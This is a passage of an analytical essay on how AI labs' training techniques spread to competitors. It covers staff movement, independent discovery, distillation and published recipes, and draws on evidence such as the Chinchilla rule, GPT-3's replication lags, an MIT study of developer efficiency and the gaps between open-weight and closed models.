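Much of what labs have in common comes from suppliers and public sources. Nvidia's H100 chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so every lab that bought them had the same reason to try training in 8 bits. Nvidia also gives away Megatron-LM, software for splitting a large model across many chips. Meta, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the volunteer group EleutherAI all used parts of it to build language models. If their models are split up in the same way, the likely reason is that they all used this software.

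Published papers have a similar effect. When a paper reports that a method works on small models but breaks down on larger ones, everyone who reads it has the same next experiment to run.

Historians and sociologists of science have long studied simultaneous discoveries, such as calculus by Newton and Leibniz and natural selection by Darwin and Wallace. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once the knowledge it depends on exists. Even independent discoverers usually have something in common. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Malthus on population.

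The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that even when only one person made a discovery, someone else was often about to make it too. Scientists who read that someone has already made the discovery they are working towards usually drop the work, and no record of it survives. But a lab that doesn't know a rival has already found a technique will keep working until it finds the technique too, so the less labs publish, the more often they should duplicate one another's work.

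Suppose each of six labs would take two years on average to find a technique alone, a rate of 0.5 a year. After the first lab finds it, the chance that at least one of the other five does so within six months is 1 − e^(−0.5 × 5 × 0.5), or 71%. A second lab would therefore find most such techniques within half a year, even if nobody talked.

### Adding up the routes

The same arithmetic can include leaks. Suppose a rival acquires a technique through people at a rate of T per year, by inferring it from the product at a rate of P, and by inventing it independently at a rate of I. The total rate is r = T + P + I. The chance that the rival still lacks the technique after y years is e^(−ry), and it waits 1/r years on average.

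Before release there is no product to study, so P is zero. Suppose, with rates invented for illustration, that transfer (T) and independent discovery (I) are each 0.5 a year. The total is then 1 a year, and a rival takes 12 months on average to get the technique. Halving T lowers the total to 0.75 a year and raises the average wait only to 16 months. With five such rivals, the average wait until the first one gets the technique is a fifth of the wait for any given one.

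| Average wait before release | Normal transfer | Transfer halved | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given rival | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| First of five rivals | 2.4 months | 3.2 months | 4.8 months |
| Third of five rivals | 9.4 months | 12.5 months | 18.8 months |
| Last of five rivals | 27 months | 37 months | 55 months |

Halving transfer between labs gives a lab less than an extra month as the only one with the technique. But it keeps the technique from most competitors for about three months longer, which could cover a whole product release.

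The benefit is greater for ideas that nobody else is pursuing. If I is only 0.05, halving transfer raises one rival's average wait from 22 months to 40. The benefit is much smaller after the product is released. If customers' access to it adds a P of 3 a year to the original rates, the average wait is three months, and halving transfer lengthens that wait by about six days.

In the model with constant rates, the share of acquisitions that come through transfer is T/r, however long the wait. In the example, it is half after one month and half after three years. People tend to assume that somebody talked when a competitor matches a technique within weeks, but a quick match is evidence of a leak only if the other routes are slow to start.

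In practice they often are, which is one of several ways in which the model's assumptions are too simple:

- It assumes constant rates, but a research project takes time, so a rival starting from nothing is unlikely to finish in the first few weeks. A very quick match suggests some kind of head start, which could be a leak or the rival's own earlier work.
- It treats the routes as separate. A rumour can persuade a team to begin the experiments that lead it to the technique, and then the technique has partly spread and partly been invented again.
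- It treats the rivals as independent. A new paper or chip may set several of them to work at once, and a rival that gets the technique may leak it to the others.
- It counts a rival as having the technique as soon as it has the information. Building a working version can take many more months.

### The Chinchilla rule

The rule for balancing a model's size against its training data is a good test case because at least three labs reportedly knew it before it was public. With a fixed budget, a lab can train a larger model or use more tokens (pieces of text), but not both.

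In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that favoured larger models. They had used the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length, which made extra data look less useful than it was. The schedule sets how quickly the adjustments to a model's weights shrink during training. Other developers followed a similar approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

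DeepMind corrected the rule in March 2022 after training more than 400 models. *Chinchilla scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, summarises the result as doubling the training data whenever the model's size doubles. DeepMind's demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. It cost roughly as much to train as Gopher and outperformed it. Ben Cottier, who studied GPT-3's spread for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated that the new rule cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 to about a third.

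If Shlegeris is right that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the rule, they could have learned it in several ways.

Each lab could have found the rule itself. OpenAI had posed the question, and Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021 with several of his co-authors and others. Anyone who repeated their experiments with a better learning-rate schedule would have had a good chance of noticing the mistake. Either company could afford to do so because the experiments used small models.

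OpenAI could also have corrected the rule before Anthropic's founders left, in which case they would have taken the correction with them. Or someone at DeepMind could have told a friend during the months it took to train Chinchilla and write the paper. Independent discovery and the founders' move both seem likelier than a tip from DeepMind, since OpenAI and Anthropic both employed people who had worked on exactly this problem. But if the discoveries were independent, the technique didn't spread at all, whereas the founders' move would mean it was found once and spread when staff changed employer.

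The word "knew" is also ambiguous here. A researcher who suspected that models needed more training text knew part of the rule, but would still have needed experiments to learn that the right amount was closer to 20 tokens per parameter than to five.

### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI published GPT-3's method in May 2020 but kept the weights private, so rivals didn't need a leak to learn the method. The time they took is a useful comparison because it shows how long labs can take to act on published information.

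Cottier looked for dense language models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 used. By September 2022 he had found 13, including GPT-3. The table gives some of his lags.

| Developer and model | Time after GPT-3's publication | Event |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Gopher | 7 months | Finished training |
| Naver, HyperClova | 12 months | Announced |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-1-Jumbo | About 12 months | Finished training (estimate) |
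| Google, PaLM | About 18 months | Surpassed GPT-3 (estimate) |
| Meta, OPT-175B | 23 months | Published |

Most of these developers were building on GPT-3 rather than copying it. Meta was the only one Cottier found that had set out to replicate it closely and had finished a model of the same size. He counted Meta's model, OPT-175B, as a successful replication because it scored only about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, but he later wrote that he probably wouldn't count it again. If OPT-175B is excluded, close replication took more than two years.

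Cottier thinks the shortage of computing power held rivals back most, followed by the difficulty of finding people who could run such a large training job. He estimates that computing made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and salaries for a model like GPT-3. He thinks publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped rivals up most, followed by free computing from sponsors and then open-source tools such as Megatron-LM. He knew of no case in which anyone had leaked or stolen such a model, though a theft might have gone unnoticed.

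Publicity was surprisingly important, given that every developer could read the same paper. OpenAI had written the paper to avoid hype, and public interest rose sharply only in July 2020, when early users showed that GPT-3 could write working software. DeepMind was already enlarging its language models and caught up in seven months. A former Google engineer whom Cottier consulted said Google had the money to train such a model before OpenAI did, but it wasn't clear that Google would have made this a priority.

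Cottier doubts that independent invention played much part. No other developer announced a comparable model for a year, and the trend in training budgets suggested that one would arrive about 11 months later than GPT-3 did. He guesses that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the 2020 scaling paper, someone else would have produced a similar model after six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. So a second invention may have been fairly close, but publication made it unnecessary. If six months is the median wait, the other developers together would invent such a model at a rate of about 1.4 times a year, compared with 2.5 for the five imaginary rivals above.

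Staff movement may still have played a part. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, around when Cottier estimates that GPT-3 finished training. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up its language models for safety research soon afterwards, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Nothing suggests that Irving passed on anything confidential, and experienced recruits can help a lab act quickly on a published paper without revealing secrets. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by about six months, but he couldn't tell how much of this came from insider knowledge, the paper or the excitement that followed.

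The comparison with reasoning models suggests that the time rivals take to catch up is a poor measure of secrecy. Competitors needed seven months or more to match GPT-3, whose method was published, but only two to five months to follow o1-preview, whose method OpenAI had withheld. Cost probably explains much of the difference. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and few developers were ready to spend that much on a language model in 2020. By late 2024, rivals already had large base models and could add reasoning fairly cheaply.

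### How quickly rivals learned in other industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how fast technical information reaches competitors. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked.

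By this standard, AI labs are not obviously leaky, since OpenAI kept o1's method private for at least about ten months. But a year of secrecy is less useful in AI, where a technique may be obsolete by then. Mansfield's averages also measure when information reaches rivals, and a firm that knows how a rival's process works may still need a long time to build its own.

In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business to rate, from 1 to 7, ways of learning about a competitor's technology.

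| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the product apart | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Hiring the competitor's researchers | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Talking to the competitor's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A training method is more like a manufacturing process than a product, since customers see only the result. For processes, the executives rated hiring about as highly as studying the product or reading publications, and conversation somewhat lower. These ratings are opinions about what works, not counts of how often it happens. They also varied widely, with the average score for hiring below 2.7 in about a fifth of industries and above 5 in another fifth. AI labs may belong near the top of that range because they have high staff turnover.

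### What would separate the explanations

Dated internal records would be the best evidence. A team that invents a technique usually goes through failed runs and changes of direction first, while one that was told the answer may start close to it. The records would also show when the first relevant experiment took place, and a project that began before a recruit arrived can't have been that recruit's idea. But the records are unlikely to include a remark made over dinner, and a researcher may forget where an idea came from.

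Outsiders can look for odd details that both labs share, as courts do when they treat shared bugs as evidence that one program was copied from another. Suppose transfer and independent invention seem equally likely at first, and both labs use the same arbitrary setting. If an independent team would choose that setting one time in 20 and a team that copied would keep it 16 times in 20, the odds of transfer become 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The setting has to be arbitrary, because two competent teams will both find the best setting on their own. It must also be absent from public code, which both teams could have used.

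An error in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper could help show whether another lab copied its work. Besiroglu and colleagues found that DeepMind had misestimated one of the paper's formulas, which disagreed with its other methods. When Cottier used the published formula to find the way of matching GPT-3 with the least compute, he got a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, or 78 tokens per parameter, nearly four times the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. A lab whose private plans contained the same formula with the same wrong numbers would almost certainly have got it from DeepMind, because its own experiments would be very unlikely to reproduce the error.

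A third test is whether labs that hired people who knew a technique got it before labs that didn't. The order in which reasoning models appeared doesn't fit that pattern well, but one technique is too few to draw a conclusion from. Labs also tend to hire where they are already investing, so it's hard to tell whether the hire or the investment made the difference. Google DeepMind's noncompetes could help separate the two. If recruits carry techniques, a lab that hires someone from DeepMind's London office should catch up later when that person has to take a year's leave than when they can start at once. The leave should make little difference if the lab was going to invent the technique anyway.

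Such a comparison would need a lot of data because waiting times vary widely. In the worked example, halving transfer lengthens one rival's average wait from 12 months to 16. A researcher would need about 190 dated cases with normal transfer and 190 with half as much to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The public record contains only a handful of techniques with dates as good as those for o1.

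## Do differences between labs' models show that private techniques last?

If techniques spread quickly, frontier labs with equal computing power should build about equally good models, whereas a lab that can keep its best methods secret for years should get more out of each chip than its rivals during that time. A 2026 study from MIT found large differences in efficiency between developers, but the largest were among makers of small models. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to eight months, depending heavily on the test. It is hard to tell from either result how long a secret lasts, because computing power, distillation and release dates all affect the numbers.

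### The MIT study

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model, they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and an estimate of the computing power used to train it. They wanted to know how much of the variation in scores came from computing power, from progress shared across the field, and from the company that built the model.

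They first corrected the scores for lucky guesses and converted them to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 80% has log-odds of about 1.4. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The period effect stands for shared progress and has one value for each of three release periods. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, has one value for each company. The model effect is whatever remains.

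Any of these effects can be converted into an amount of computing power. Microsoft's developer effect is 1.407, measured against a group of small developers. If a small developer's model scores 50%, a Microsoft model trained with the same computing power should score about 80%. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 0.789 on the same scale as the developer effect, so the small developer would need 1.407 / 0.789 = 1.78 tenfold increases, or about 61 times as much computing power, to reach 80%. By this measure, Microsoft is about 61 times as efficient as the small developers.

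By the same conversion, shared progress cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Models from the same company also varied: after allowing for computing power and release period, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. That is the difference between scoring 50% and 78%. A company's models can all draw on the same secrets, so efficiency differences this large can arise without secrecy between firms.

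### Why computing power explains so much at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also concluded that computing power explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Computing power grew almost 5,000-fold and contributed 2.9 to that increase. Shared progress contributed 0.7, and the difference between Meta and OpenAI contributed 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

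This comparison mainly measures progress over time. Computing power could explain nearly all of the improvement between 2023 and 2025 even if techniques explained most of the difference between two rivals in the same month. So the 80% to 90% figure doesn't show that frontier labs have the same methods.

It also depends on an outsider's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is eight times Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, a later model from xAI. If the true figure were a tenth as large and the rest of the equation stayed the same, computing power would still contribute 2.1 of the 2.5. The conclusion also held when Mertens and colleagues left out all the models whose computing power came from this source. The best recent model left was DeepSeek's V3, which used only about 80 times as much computing power as Llama 2 70B. Computing power was still the largest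 contributor.

### How far apart the frontier labs are

The developer effects are a better guide to whether rivals share methods. The table shows developers' efficiency relative to Google, calculated from the study's coefficients. One column uses all 809 models, and the other uses a separate regression on the 61 models from major developers that took the most computing power to train.

| Developer | All 809 models | 61 largest models |
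|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.9 | Below 0.00001 |
| Microsoft | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| xAI | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Google | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.4 | 0.9 |

In the full sample, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all within about a factor of two of one another, a much smaller range than the 41-fold spread within a single company. This fits the view that frontier labs know most of one another's methods, or at least have equally good ones.

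Among the largest models, the range grows to nearly sevenfold. This is partly because ten times as much computing power raises the log-odds by only 0.467 in this group, so making up the same difference in scores takes more computing power. Microsoft's lead almost disappears. Nvidia drops from first place to last and, by this estimate, would be over 100,000 times less efficient than Google, which can't be a sensible measure of its engineers' knowledge. A few unusual models can evidently decide a company's result.

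The estimates are also very uncertain for the labs that matter most here. OpenAI's central estimate is about ten times the efficiency of the small developers, but given the standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 550 times. The standard errors for Anthropic and xAI are similar. Comparisons between frontier labs may be somewhat more precise, because their estimates share some of the same errors. But xAI's first place among the four is not credible, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size.

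### What a developer effect contains

A company can have a high developer effect without a secret method. Mertens and colleagues' definition of secret sauce includes good datasets, engineering skill and the use of a stronger model as a teacher. Microsoft, for example, trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and published reports about how it did so. Microsoft's apparent efficiency therefore comes partly from computing power that others used on the larger models.

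Nvidia's Minitron 4B is an even clearer case. It is the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% in the study, and it used about a fiftieth of the computing power of the first model to reach that score. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The study's figure for its training compute matches training a 4-billion-parameter model on roughly 100 billion tokens, so it appears to leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

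The estimates of computing power also mostly leave out post-training. Developers rarely publish how many tokens they used for it, so Mertens and colleagues usually had only the pretraining figure. Many entries were adaptations of the same base models, with 211 base models accounting for 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data. When two versions of a base model get different scores, the equation treats the higher-scoring one as more efficient, although its developer may have used more computing power for post-training.

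MMLU-Pro is only one test, and some companies may have prepared their models for it better than others. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with difficult maths problems. Computing power still explained about three-quarters of frontier performance, but the spread within companies rose from 41-fold to 186-fold, and secret sauce contributed somewhat more to the growth of maths ability. Some developers had probably concentrated on maths.

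The study's most serious limit on the question of secrecy is its exclusion of ten reasoning models, including o1. The exclusion was reasonable because these models also use a lot of computing power when they answer, which the data didn't cover. But it removed the best-documented example of a valuable private technique. When Mertens and colleagues put the ten models back in, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Epoch AI estimates that since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Models without reasoning advanced by only 6 points a year. The MIT results therefore describe progress in models without reasoning, and private methods may have mattered more for reasoning models, which have progressed faster.

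### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Another way to look for lasting secrets is to measure how long other labs take to match the leading lab's models. Most of the data are on open-weight models, because anyone can test them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model's release a public closed model first scored as well or better on an index that combines several tests.

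| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

There is no clear trend in these numbers. The gap grows between releases, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64.

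Averages over time have not changed much either. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months for January to late May 2026. The later figure would be six months if an open model had to outscore the closed one, rather than come close enough that the difference could be chance. The average score difference over the same months was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Because the 2026 gap could be four, six or seven months depending on the method, a change from three months to four is weak evidence that followers have fallen further behind.

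According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months after 2023, with an average of seven. This is longer than the open-weight gap, probably in part because American companies such as Meta made some of the best open-weight models. Differences in score can look much more dramatic than these lags, but even a small difference can take months to close. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

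The choice of test matters even more. DeepSeek's published results suggested that its V4 model was as good as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests, some non-public, and put V4 about eight months behind. V4 scored 96% on one maths contest, against 95% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44% against 60% on a private test of translating software between programming languages. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so a small gap on one may overstate how well a follower has mastered the leader's methods.

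Skill at cyberattacks is a useful check because several organisations test it with tasks of their own:

- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared recent open-weight models with earlier closed ones in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. It scored where closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
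- Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the best models did so in about 20.

Epoch AI's October figure is higher than much of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the gap may not have widened over the summer. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. A follower can evidently be much further behind in a specialised skill than in general ability.

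### Computing power and distillation

These gaps measure how long a follower took to reach the same performance, by whatever means. The follower may have used worse methods with more computing power, or the same methods with less. Most open-weight developers have much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

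Moonshot, one such developer, released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and, much less certainly, 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, or about eleven times as many. Buck Shlegeris bases his argument that labs have little secret sauce on results like this.

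Distillation weakens this argument because it passes on some of the benefit of a stronger model's computing power and methods without revealing the methods. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. The savings vary a lot by subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 92.8% on a maths benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on hard science questions, against R1's 71.5%.

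According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If better methods also triple what the leaders get out of each operation every year, their effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. By this rough calculation, a follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the computing power should be a year behind. If it is only four months behind, it is getting 4.6 times as much out of each operation as the leader. The table shows what this would mean for its methods.

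| Computing power saved by distillation | Follower's methods if four months behind | Follower's methods if seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 times better than the leader's | 2.6 times better |
| Threefold | 1.5 times better | 1.1 times worse |
| Tenfold | 2.2 times worse | 3.8 times worse |

If methods double in efficiency every eight months, methods 2.2 times worse are about nine months out of date, and methods 3.8 times worse are over 15 months out of date. So a developer whose model is four months behind could have better methods than the leader or methods that are nine months out of date, depending almost entirely on how much it gained from distillation, which outsiders don't know.

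Sources interviewed by Reuters also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

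Recent attempts to block distillation may help settle this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation. If Chinese models now fall further behind while researchers move and talk as before, their earlier progress probably owed less to techniques that had spread. But the effect of blocking distillation will be hard to separate from that of new American restrictions on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power.

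### Release dates and published recipes

Raschka's measure starts at a closed model's public release, but the lab may have had the technique for much longer. By this count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, the time since o1-preview came out. OpenAI had kept the method private for at least ten months before releasing o1-preview, so DeepSeek was more like 14 months behind the discovery. Leading labs also keep some of their best models private or offer them only to selected customers, which makes the measured gap too small.

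The gap between labs' models can overstate how long a technique stayed private, because a follower needs time to use what it learns. Epoch AI gives the example of a training run that takes three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. A lab that learned a technique on the day of a rival's release could therefore still trail by three or four months.

Published recipes, such as DeepSeek's for R1, reduce the gap without any leak. But the leading labs can read them too and have more chips to apply them with. Information that flows in both directions may improve everyone's models while leaving the gap the same.

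### Lasting secrets or a supply of new ones?

The strongest evidence that private techniques last comes from the differences between developers in the MIT study and the six- to eight-month gaps on private and specialised tests. On this reading, some companies consistently get more from their computing power, and followers look closer to the leaders than they are because they distil the leaders' models and prepare for public benchmarks. The evidence that techniques spread quickly comes from the small differences between frontier labs in the full MIT sample, and from open-weight developers that stay within a few months of the leaders with a tenth of the computing power.

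Comparing closed labs with one another avoids some of these problems, since they all have large budgets. In late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The four-point range equals less than four months of progress and is within the margin of error. Like the full MIT sample, these scores don't show any frontier lab with a large and lasting lead in efficiency. But labs with different secrets of equal value would also get similar scores, so the scores don't prove that the labs share methods.

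Even a lasting lead wouldn't prove that any one secret had lasted. Suppose a lab finds a technique every six months that doubles its efficiency, and its rivals acquire each one six months later. The lab is always twice as efficient as its rivals, although it keeps each secret for only six months. Another lab might have a single technique of the same value and keep it secret for the whole two and a half years of the MIT data. Mertens and colleagues' equation would give both labs the same developer effect. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would need to know which techniques each model used, and the labs don't publish that.

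## What would it take for a lab to keep its techniques private?

A lab would have to limit the details of each technique to the few dozen people who need them, and accept slower research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that this was feasible, although the labs were then making little effort. Others in the industry think that secrets this small will always leak. OpenAI has since closed off some projects from the rest of its staff. Its record suggests that a lab can protect the details of a method for some time, but can't hide that the method exists. Nobody appears to have measured how much such precautions slow research.

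### Aschenbrenner's argument

In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner complained that AI labs had the security of ordinary start-ups. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs could see the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. Researchers talked too freely at parties in San Francisco, and outsiders could look in through the office windows. A Chinese lab could also hire someone who knew all the secrets. Friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper, offering senior jobs.

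He still thought the secrets were "defensible". Many people at a lab have to know the basic idea behind a breakthrough, but he guessed that only dozens need the key details of how to make it work. A lab could vet those people, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely.

Whether a technique stays private depends heavily on how many people know it. At the illustrative rate of one leak a year per thousand people, details known to 50 people will very probably stay private for a year, while an idea known to 2,000 people probably won't. A lab that followed Aschenbrenner's advice would therefore often keep the details private but not the idea. Protecting the details could still be very valuable. The early press reports about Q*, for example, didn't give OpenAI's rivals a usable method.

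"Dozens" may be too low an estimate of how many people need to know some techniques. It roughly fits o1, for which OpenAI credited 28 people with leading or foundational work on reasoning. But a new number format for training affects the code that runs on the chips, the software that splits the model across them and the tests that catch errors, so engineers on several teams need the details.

Aschenbrenner also gives an example from nuclear physics, where Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi in 1940 not to publish his finding that graphite could help to sustain a chain reaction. In Germany, Walther Bothe then concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite wouldn't work, so the German project turned to heavy water. A lab's silence could likewise leave a rival's mistake uncorrected. But Fermi's secret was a single measurement, and the prospect of a German bomb gave the physicists who knew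 it an unusually strong reason to keep quiet.

### Are trading firms a good comparison?

Aschenbrenner's main commercial example is quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. Several people told him they could wipe out their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms stay ahead. This evidence is second-hand and leaves out firms that lost their secrets and closed. Jane Street itself sued the hedge fund Millennium and two former traders in April 2024, alleging that they had taken a valuable strategy. The parties settled that December.

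The difference in secrecy between traders and AI researchers seems to depend more on how much value a secret loses when a competitor learns it than on pay. Both can earn millions of dollars a year, so pay probably doesn't explain much. A trading strategy can become nearly worthless once another firm uses it, because both firms then compete for the same profit. Under von Hippel's model of engineers who swap know-how, traders have nothing to gain from swapping strategies, because almost all of a strategy's value comes from having it exclusively. A better training method still improves a lab's models after its rivals have it, so the lab loses less when its researchers talk.

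Trading firms in New York, Chicago and London can also use noncompetes to delay an employee's move to a competitor, which AI labs in California normally can't do.

An AI lab also has to let customers use what it makes, whereas a trading firm doesn't sell its models and its competitors see little more than prices and trades. OpenAI's reasoning method, for instance, stayed private for much longer before the release of o1-preview than after it. The comparison with trading therefore works best for techniques that a lab hasn't released, or that leave no visible trace in the product.

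Trading firms can also share each secret with fewer people. A firm can run many strategies side by side, each with its own team, whereas a lab tries to combine its best techniques in one flagship model. If AI researchers hid discoveries from their own colleagues, as Mark Chen saw traders do, they would find it hard to build a model together.

### The claim that nobody can keep these secrets

In a remark quoted in *Situational Awareness*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen assumes that American labs are "fully penetrated" and that China downloads their research and code every night. He offers no evidence there, and the history of reasoning models counts against his claim. With nightly downloads, a Chinese lab could have had OpenAI's early results by late 2023, but DeepSeek showed nothing comparable until November 2024.

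Dean expected techniques to be much harder to protect than weights, and thought even a fairly amateur attempt to steal them might succeed. Dean doubted that American labs would improve their office and staff security enough by the end of 2026 to stop a well-funded criminal group, and forecast that they could resist the most capable states only in 2028, after cutting the number of insiders to about 100 and using AI to monitor them.

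Dario Amodei of Anthropic is somewhat more hopeful. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that stopping other states from stealing the most powerful models for two years would be very difficult, but possible with help from the American government and from AI models themselves. He said an American lead of more than two years "isn't feasible". A month later he told the Council on Foreign Relations that people trying to steal American labs' algorithmic secrets "may be succeeding".

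All three are mainly concerned with China. A rival company in San Francisco has easier ways to get a technique. It can find the technique independently or hire people who know it. Better security can limit what a departing researcher knows, but it can't stop a competitor from running the same experiment.

A lab benefits even if it keeps a technique private only until its next product release, as OpenAI did with o1, or until something better replaces it.

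### Have the labs drawn apart?

*Situational Awareness* also makes a forecast that people can now check. Aschenbrenner thought many companies had good models in 2024 because the leading labs had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. Now that they had stopped, he expected much larger gaps between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models. He predicted that a few American labs would have methods as useful as having ten or a hundred times as much computing power, unless those methods leaked.

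He estimated that methods normally improve about threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals about two years of progress, and a hundredfold advantage about four. The gaps between public models are much smaller. The leading American labs' best models were less than four months of progress apart in May 2026, and open-weight models have stayed within about eight months of the best closed ones. The leading labs may be further ahead with models they haven't released, but outsiders can't measure that.

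DeepSeek didn't need a leak to develop its recipe for reasoning models, because it already had the algorithm and could study o1. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company able to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American labs. This weakens a reply Aschenbrenner could make, that the gaps stayed small because the secrets leaked. He predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and DeepSeek published its recipe only about seven months later.

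American labs also blame distillation. They told the *New York Times* in June 2026 that Chinese rivals were using it to narrow the gap quickly, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. If the labs are right, a lab can keep its methods secret and still lose much of its lead. Locked offices and project clearances don't prevent distillation, so a lab would also have to restrict what customers can do with its models.

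### How RAND studied the problem

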